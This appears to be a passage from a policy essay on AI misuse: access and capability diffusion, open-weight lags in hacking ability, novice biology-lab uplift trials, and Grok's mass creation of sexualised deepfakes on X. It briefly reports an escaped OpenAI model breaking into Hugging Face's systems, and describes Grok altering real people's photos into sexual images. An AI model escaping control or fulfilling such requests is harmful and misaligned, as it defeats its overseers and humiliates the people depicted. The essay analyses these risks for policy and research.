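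Murray and colleagues' models use the same multiplication, and their simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts said that AI in late 2025 could not help much with sophisticated methods of breaking in, but that a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. OpenAI's Astra has since shown this kind of ability. This example supports the multiplication but not the view that ease of use is a separate source of risk, because greater capability removed the obstacle.

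For other people, a much weaker model may be enough to remove the last obstacle. A fraudster may have fake accounts and a list of phone numbers but not speak the victims' language. A teenager with a grudge may have a photograph but no editing skills. But a friendlier chat app would do little for a would-be bioterrorist who still could not do the laboratory work. Montague (2023) notes Sandberg and Nelson's own warning that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about which attackers pose the greatest threat.

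Researchers could test the argument by measuring people's success at each step with and without the tool. The argument would be wrong if people who got past the supposed last obstacle then failed just as often at another one, or if help with easy steps mattered as much as help with that obstacle. The second possibility is realistic because steps can affect one another. In some of Murray and colleagues' models, attackers always succeed in gathering information about their targets, but doing it *well* makes the later steps more likely to work.

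### Legitimate users benefit too

The features that make a model easier to misuse also make it easier to use well. Solaiman and colleagues note that a simple interface lets people without technical training complete technical tasks, and that support for more languages lets more people work in their own language.

The same is true of training a model to do what users ask, which makes it more useful but also easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many methods for making AI helpful and controllable plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are mainly concerned with hypothetical future AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, but they suggest that a milder version of the trade-off may apply today.

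If easier access multiplies good and bad uses by the same factor, a product whose benefits outweighed its harms will do even more good on balance. This is a strong defence of general-purpose chatbots, although the victims of misuse may get none of the benefits. It is a weaker defence of tools for particular tasks, because harmful uses may grow faster than legitimate ones. For example, a shopkeeper who needs a photograph edited could already hire a designer. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate would have trouble finding a designer willing to make one, so an editing tool that never refuses makes more difference to the teenager.

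Restrictions can also hinder people who fight abuse. Participants in Kelley and colleagues' workshops wanted AI to find harmful material, moderate content in languages for which platforms have too few staff, and spare moderators from seeing the worst images. But a model that avoids every topic involving children is useless to child-safety experts, who may turn to less secure open-weight models instead. Kelley and colleagues suggest giving these experts special access to closed models. This would make a model easier for them to use without making it easier for everyone, but it only works if the developer still controls who can use the model.

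## The view that access will spread and defences matter more than limits

A developer controls who can use an ability only until someone else releases a model that has it. The third view accepts that easier access leads to more misuse, but holds that almost every ability will spread within months or a few years. It therefore favours putting most effort into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that nobody can now keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users.

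### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread with a simple model of training costs:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into calculations, and improves as chips get better. The other function, f_a, converts calculations into performance, and improves as algorithms do. Progress in either has two effects:

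- The *access effect* is that a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it.
- The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders reach new abilities first.

Training a program to sort photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that calculations per dollar doubled about every two years, while the number of calculations needed for this test halved every nine months. Over four years, the first trend would divide the cost by about 4 and the second by about 40. Together they would divide it by about 160, bringing $1,000 down to about $6.

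Both effects were visible in July 2026, when Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model at hacking. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, assessed Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Defenders can use that lead to find flaws before attackers with weaker models do. But the lead is worth less for tasks where a better model no longer makes a practical difference. If a cloned voice already fools the victim's family, for example, the fraudster doesn't need a better one.

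Another assumption of the basic model is that people can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights removes the training cost for everyone else. How quickly access spreads then depends partly on the capable developer most willing to publish.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, draws a policy from this pattern. She distinguishes two kinds of target. A government that wants to watch the most advanced systems has a *frontier target*, and can concentrate on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A government that wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox has a *fixed-capability target*, and must watch more people every year. Toner compares the second case to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until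 inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen this period by delaying the release of open equivalents, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

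The benefit depends on how long the preparation takes:

period of exposure = time needed to build defences − (warning before the ability appears + lag before it spreads)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence takes 24 months to build, forecasters give 6 months' warning before a dangerous ability appears, and the ability then takes 7 months to spread. If work on the defence starts at the warning, people are exposed for 11 months. Delaying an open release by 3 months reduces this to 8 months, but if the government does nothing for the first year, the exposure rises to 20 months even with the delay.

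Toner accepts some limits, and suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation want only to delay access by a year or two, which is close to Toner's own position. Toner mainly disagrees with people who want to block access indefinitely.

### How long the lag is

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary with the ability measured and the test used. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry measured them for Epoch AI with a combined index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

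| Models compared with the closed frontier | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that run on one gaming card, general ability (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

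The lag is not shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's figure for general ability was 3 months in October 2025, while AISI's for hacking had been 6 to 10 months through most of that year. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Because companies keep some of their best models to themselves, open models trail the best *existing* models by more than any of these figures.

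*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives a newer figure for personal computers, though it measures improvement over time rather than a lag. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the score of the best open-weight model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on one intelligence index, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes.

Prices fall even faster. Epoch AI found that, on six benchmarks, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. For GPT-4's score on doctoral-level science questions, the factor was 40. At that rate, a $1,000 job would cost $25 after one year and about 60 cents after two. The fastest declines were recent when Epoch AI published these figures in 2025, and it warned that they might not last. At 2026 prices, on tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus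 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

### How long one buffer lasted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. They say the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

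When the buffer ended depends on what counts as the same ability. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3, but it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos Preview, which puts the buffer at less than five months. But they work for a competitor of Z.ai, and Barry's index rates GLM-5.3 lower, at about the level of the best models in early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

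A later AISI test, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three simulated networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted no more than about seven months.

That is shorter than past trends implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models had followed the old trend, with their usual lag of four to seven months, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up.

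Firefox is close to a best case for defence, because Mozilla has a skilled security team and can update most users' browsers automatically. Even so, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit the interval between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Mozilla can shorten that interval, but doing so is much harder for hospitals that run old software on medical equipment.

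Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, was having doubts by late October, after a wave of serious flaws nicknamed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still thought that the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", but expected the surge in flaws to take a long time to level off.

### Defences outside the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends complementing these controls with adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given ability at a given level of access. People can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage.

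*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, proposed putting the main defences downstream of the model, in the systems an attacker has to get through. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so a model's developer can do little about phishing, and spam filters have to be the main defence.

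The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that limits on models create a single point of failure, because one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat them. The damage would be worse if people had relied on the limits and built no other defences. Keeping the limits effective would also require increasingly intrusive rules, such as government approval of each model release.

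Their main precedent is the automated flaw-finding software that Kapoor and colleagues also mentioned in 2024. These free tools have outperformed unaided experts for years, yet they came to be used mostly for defence because defenders know their own systems better and have fuller access to them. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the older tools mostly helped find flaws, and an attacker must also build an attack that uses them. Epoch AI's analysis shows that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building such attacks.

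Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition, and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. They also admit that the American government is poor at building defences. Restricting a few companies takes one order from the executive, whereas better defences need laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is a serious practical problem for their view, because a government that can't build defences will waste the buffer. They reply that it should develop this capacity anyway, since the next dangerous technology will require it too.

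### Open access as a defence

Limits on models also restrict defenders. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company, and nobody can withdraw the model or change it without warning. AISI lists these advantages and adds that some safety research, including some of its own, is impossible without access to the weights.

Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped model broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated and points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

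The disagreement is partly about which defenders people have in mind. A technology company with its own engineers can use an open model the day it is released. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that an open licence does not make a system accessible to people who lack the data, computers and expertise to run it. Many hospitals lack these, as do many would-be attackers, but one capable gang can attack a hundred hospitals, and each hospital needs its own defence.

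In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) take a middle position. They want developers to publish weights only after showing that they can manage the risks, while governments prepare society. They count nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, but concede there is little direct evidence of the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models.

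### When defence is slow

This view is hardest to defend for biological attacks. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but vaccines have to be tested and manufactured. Pilz and colleagues treat biotechnology as a possible exception to the rule that the side with the better model wins, because even a very capable model may not help defenders find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design.

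The buffer for some of this help may already have ended. In 2025 Toner judged that models were close to helping novices create known pathogens, and that preparation should start at once. By June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. GLM-5.2's overall ability suggests that open models have passed the level that worried Toner, although overall ability does not measure how much a model can help with pathogens.

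Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments can make the physical steps of an attack harder now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and that this works whether or not the attacker uses AI. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Screening and stockpiles may be feasible within a short buffer, but new vaccines probably are not.

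Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short and that the result could be catastrophic, but still expects preparation to achieve more than a clampdown on access. Pilz and colleagues are more supportive of limits, and want governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread of abilities that heavily favour attackers. This fits the rest of their argument, because delay is most useful where defences take longest to build.

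Fake sexual images of real people are harder to defend against. The harm begins as soon as other people see the picture, and potential victims have no reasonable precaution comparable to installing a security update. A more advanced model does not help much either, because proving that a picture is fake does not undo the humiliation. Most of what remains is what Bernardi and colleagues call remedy. Websites can remove copies and block reposts, and courts can punish the people who made the images.

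Defenders of this view can reply that limits on models do no better, because capable image generators already run on ordinary phones and laptops. This is a good argument against relying on limits alone, but it does not show that defences can replace them. Restricting the easiest tools could still prevent some impulsive misuse, whereas removal starts only after somebody has found an image and reported it.

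## Do images, audio and video help novices with laboratory work?

How much a model can help someone without training matters under all three views. Researchers have tested this in biology by letting novices use AI models in a real laboratory.

Laboratory skill is partly tacit, which is one reason to expect little help. An instruction to wait until the cells look healthy is no use to a beginner who has never seen healthy cells. Scientists often solve such problems by showing their results to a colleague. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist recalls PhD students bringing more experienced researchers pictures of their cells, pages from their notebooks and ideas about what to try next.

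A model that accepts photographs might take the colleague's place. A novice could photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Image input could make a model more useful to a novice attacker even if its knowledge of biology stayed the same, but only if the model reads the picture correctly and gives good advice that the novice can follow.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well models diagnose laboratory problems, often from a picture. Götting and colleagues published it in 2025 with SecureBio, a group that works to prevent pandemics. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public benchmarks in AI companies' assessments of biological risk. Anthropic, for example, used it to test Claude Mythos 5.1 on virology questions that include images.

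SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include a picture and 101 are text only.

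Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Many include pictures because troubleshooting often means deciding what an ambiguous result shows. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material, and researchers use the remaining methods every day for good purposes. A high score therefore shows skill at practical virology but does not directly measure danger.

In the usual format, a question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Virologists who answered questions in their own areas of expertise averaged 22.1%. The scoring is strict, so an expert can judge most statements correctly and still score low. If a question has six statements and an expert has an independent 78% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 23%.

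| Who took the test | Score | Share of statements judged correctly, if every question had six |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% | 78% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% | 91% |

The models clearly outperform the virologists, but by less than the headline scores suggest. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model beat every expert who had taken the test. The next score is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and the latest is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra refused some questions, and OpenAI also gives an upper bound of 63.1%, which counts those refusals as correct answers.

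According to SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on these questions. A model that only matches it today is far behind the frontier but may still answer them better than a typical expert.

### What the pictures add

Published scores show no sign that models do worse on questions that include laboratory pictures, as we would expect if they were bad at reading them. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists both on the text-only questions and on the full test, where most questions have pictures.

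The questions with pictures and the questions without them are about different problems, so these similar ratios do not show how much a picture helps. To measure that, researchers would have to test the model on the same problem with either a photograph or a novice's written description of what the photograph shows.

The VCT also makes the model's job easier than it would be in a novice's laboratory. An expert has written the question and included the relevant background, and the list of statements shows the model what to look for. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials and AI models can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. That may be true of beginners who know they are stuck, but it is less convincing for those who have made a mistake without noticing.

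Models that score well on the VCT do not always do well on other kinds of troubleshooting. On OpenAI's open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold was 54%, based on the 80th percentile of a group of scientists with doctorates. In November 2026 the company introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built on images from scientific papers may miss.

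### An eight-week trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. It describes earlier hands-on studies, including ones by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, as rare and either very small or short.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, including its image tools. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without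 safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous requests.

The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

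| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI helps people complete the whole sequence. If AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

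AI probably helped with cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance across all participants (P = 0.059), but meets it among the 128 people with good attendance (P = 0.025). However, the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false positive.

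After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The clearest sign of benefit is in partial progress. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the comparison group. This could matter outside the trial, because a person with more than eight weeks might go on to finish the tasks. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

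### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

In the trial, more than half of the people without AI managed cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge, both for sterile technique and for judging the health of cells by eye. The result casts some doubt on the idea that novices fail mainly because they lack such knowledge. OpenAI still treats tacit knowledge and troubleshooting as one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to create a known biological threat.

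Assembling DNA was much harder than the researchers had expected, and part of the difficulty was in the computer work. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and materials, and models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A photograph would not have corrected a bad choice of DNA fragment, because the mistake would not be visible in it.

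Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find a larger benefit, even if no participant uploaded photographs. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Why the trial does not isolate image input

About 60% of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyse. The number of images a person uploaded did not predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check. There are several problems with concluding from this that photographs don't help.

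The participants chose when to upload photographs, and those who were struggling may have uploaded more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that photographs raise a struggling participant's chance of success from 40% to 55%, while a confident participant succeeds 75% of the time without them. If only struggling participants upload photographs, those who use them will succeed less often than those who don't, even though the photographs help.

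The estimate is also imprecise. Hong and colleagues measured how the odds of success changed with the number of images and found an odds ratio of 0.95, where 1 means no relationship. The 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 1.52, so the result is consistent with a moderate benefit or a moderate disadvantage.

Most importantly, the trial had no group whose models accepted only text. The AI group got better search, written explanations and image analysis together, so comparing it with the internet group cannot separate their effects. If photographs helped novices while wrong written advice hindered them, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

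Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does. This fits the idea that laboratory skill is hard to put into words, but it is evidence for showing demonstrations to the novice, not for giving images to the model. According to Anthropic, even Mythos 5.1 produces only text, so the novice would still need a video to see how a technique is done properly.

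Both groups in the trial could watch YouTube, so the difference between them measures what AI adds to free video demonstrations. AI might add more for someone who had only written instructions, but novices outside the trial can watch YouTube too.

### A much larger effect at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped novices a great deal on tasks that involved no laboratory work. Across eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets had scores from experts with only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

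The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems. Each of them worked either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models had safeguards, unlike those in the laboratory trial, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

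The study has some weaknesses. Participants knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI more skilfully than a typical novice. A few also found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, although Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other.

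### Why the two studies differ

The difference between the two studies has more to do with the tasks and with what people could achieve using the internet alone. Better models don't explain it, because both studies gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others.

The computer study included questions from the VCT, and SecureBio had removed every VCT question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The internet group was therefore almost certain to do badly on those questions, which favors AI in a comparison with web search. Nobody screened the laboratory tasks in this way, and 55% of the internet group completed cell culture, so a model could not have made people four times as likely to complete it.

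All-or-nothing scoring can also turn a modest improvement into a large ratio. Suppose that novices judge 61% of statements correctly without AI and 77% with it. On questions with six statements, they would score about 5% and 21%, a fourfold difference. The coding tasks were not scored this way, so this does not apply to them. Still, accuracy 4.16 times as high does not mean that understanding was higher by the same factor.

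Another difference is that a novice at a computer can copy the model's answer, while a novice in a laboratory has to turn it into a physical action. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so copying would often have been a good strategy. Novices in a laboratory also have to work out what to ask, while the computer study gave them questions written by experts.

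A mistake can also matter more in laboratory work than on a test, because one wrong choice early in a task can spoil everything that follows. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 still tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. An expert may notice such a mistake in time, but a novice will probably carry on and discover days later that the experiment has failed.

Inexperience is probably only part of the reason that AI gives novices limited help with laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers know the right questions to ask, so something about physical work must also limit how much AI can help them.

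The two studies are consistent, because a person with AI may be able to answer very hard virology questions and still be unable to do the experiment. For biological risk, the computer study is better evidence about planning and design, and the laboratory trial is better evidence about whether a novice could carry out the plan.

### Live guidance through a camera

A photograph helps only if the novice takes one, and novices usually have to realise that something may be wrong before they do. Live video could remove this requirement. If the novice wore glasses with a camera, the model could follow the work, compare it with the next step in the procedure and give a spoken warning. The novice could also ask questions aloud without stopping work.

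Hong and colleagues suggest that models may need interfaces of this kind, including augmented reality, to become more useful to novices. They cite LabOS, which Cong and colleagues presented in 2025 as an AI "co-scientist" that sees and works with people. They also cite work by Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann on AI agents that capture and share laboratory practice. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test anything similar, so it provides little evidence about what live guidance could do.

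Live video may help novices less than enthusiasts might hope. Two colourless liquids look the same on camera, and contamination may be invisible until much later. The model also has to respond quickly and avoid false alarms, or the novice will start to ignore it. The small Gemma model from the first section processed a filmed presentation as sound plus one still per second, which would miss many hand movements. A weaker model that runs on a laptop may therefore be able to comment on the result of a step but not supervise the step itself.

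### A trial that would settle the question

To find out what images and video add, researchers would need to give groups of people the same model with different kinds of input. Another group, using a weaker model, would test whether better input can make up for the model's lower ability.

| Group | AI model | What the model can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | None | Nothing |
| Text | Frontier | Typed questions |
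| Photographs | Frontier | Typed questions and photographs |
| Live guidance | Frontier | Text, speech and live video |
| Live guidance, weaker model | Sub-frontier | Text, speech and live video |

Every group should have the same training, materials and access to YouTube, and the researchers should use the same model versions throughout. They could ask everyone to record their work at set points, then pass the images only to the models in the relevant groups, so that the choice to take a photograph doesn't distort the results. Everyone could wear the camera glasses for the same reason. The tasks should be harmless, as they were in Hong and colleagues' trial, and the people judging the results should not know who was in which group.

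Comparing text with photographs would show what still images add. Comparing photographs with live guidance would show what speech and video add together, though another group would be needed to separate their effects. If novices did better using the weaker model with live video than the frontier model with text alone, this would be direct evidence that video and audio input can make a less capable model more useful to a novice.

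Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose that 60% of people succeed at a task with a text-only model and 75% succeed when the model can also see photographs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 150 people in each group, or 750 in all, almost five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. To detect a change in a rare outcome, such as a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who complete the core tasks, they would need about 430 people in each group. Measuring success at single tasks and progress through the steps would be more practical.

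Researchers could run a cheaper experiment first. They could collect harmless failed experiments, ask novices to describe each one in writing, and give a model either the description or a photograph. Experts would then judge the advice without knowing which the model had received. If photographs didn't improve the advice, there would be little reason to expect them to help in a laboratory. If they made it much better, researchers could use the larger trial to test whether novices can follow it.

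## Photo editing and voice cloning aimed at real people

Someone who wants to humiliate or defraud a person can use a photograph or recording to make a model's output look or sound like a specific individual. With a picture of a classmate, a model can make a fake nude with her face instead of a stranger's, and with a clip of somebody's grandson, it can make a phone message in his voice instead of a generic one.

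### What the tools replaced

Image editors that follow written requests learn from huge numbers of pictures paired with descriptions. Many start from random noise and remove it in steps, using the request and the original photograph to guide each step. The photograph keeps the face and setting recognisable, and the request determines what changes. The model generates whatever the photograph doesn't show, so the body in a fake nude is made up, but people who know the victim still recognise the face. Someone making the same image in Photoshop had to find a matching body and blend the skin tone, light and shadows by hand.

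A voice-cloning model learns from many speakers how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm. Given a short recording, it identifies what is distinctive about one voice and reads any text aloud in that voice. Fraudsters used to need a talent for impressions, and engineers needed hours of clean recordings to make a convincing synthetic copy of someone's voice.

People can also download image models that others have fine-tuned to depict a specific celebrity, but with an AI photo editor, they can target anyone they have a single photo of.

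### How the surge on X began

"Undressing" or "nudify" apps and websites existed years before the events on X. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, make the image in private, and then post it somewhere else. On X, this took one step. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account there that anyone can mention in a reply. The target's photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok's answer was a public post.

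People had begun using Grok's account to make sexual deepfakes in summer 2025, according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates technology for families. xAI had also launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Fortune (2026) reports that the problem grew quickly in late December, when Grok apparently began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter pictures that other people had posted. The editing feature launched on December 29, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine.

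On December 31 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, a fourteenfold rise from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Seven of those nine earlier days came before the date Holyrood gives for the new feature's launch, so the comparison mixes the effect of the feature with that of Musk's publicity.

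One target was a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. According to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), one stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another then asked for something more revealing. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no reply.

### Counting the images

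Four groups or individuals estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports the results from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The Star reported a count by Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher. Conger and colleagues made an estimate for the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made the largest estimate. The figures for CCDH's sample come from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

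| Who made the estimate | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | An AI model classified them, and a person checked 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | Images that Grok's account posted in 24 hours, January 5–6 | Count of sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Two AI models classified them, and people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, sexualised women |
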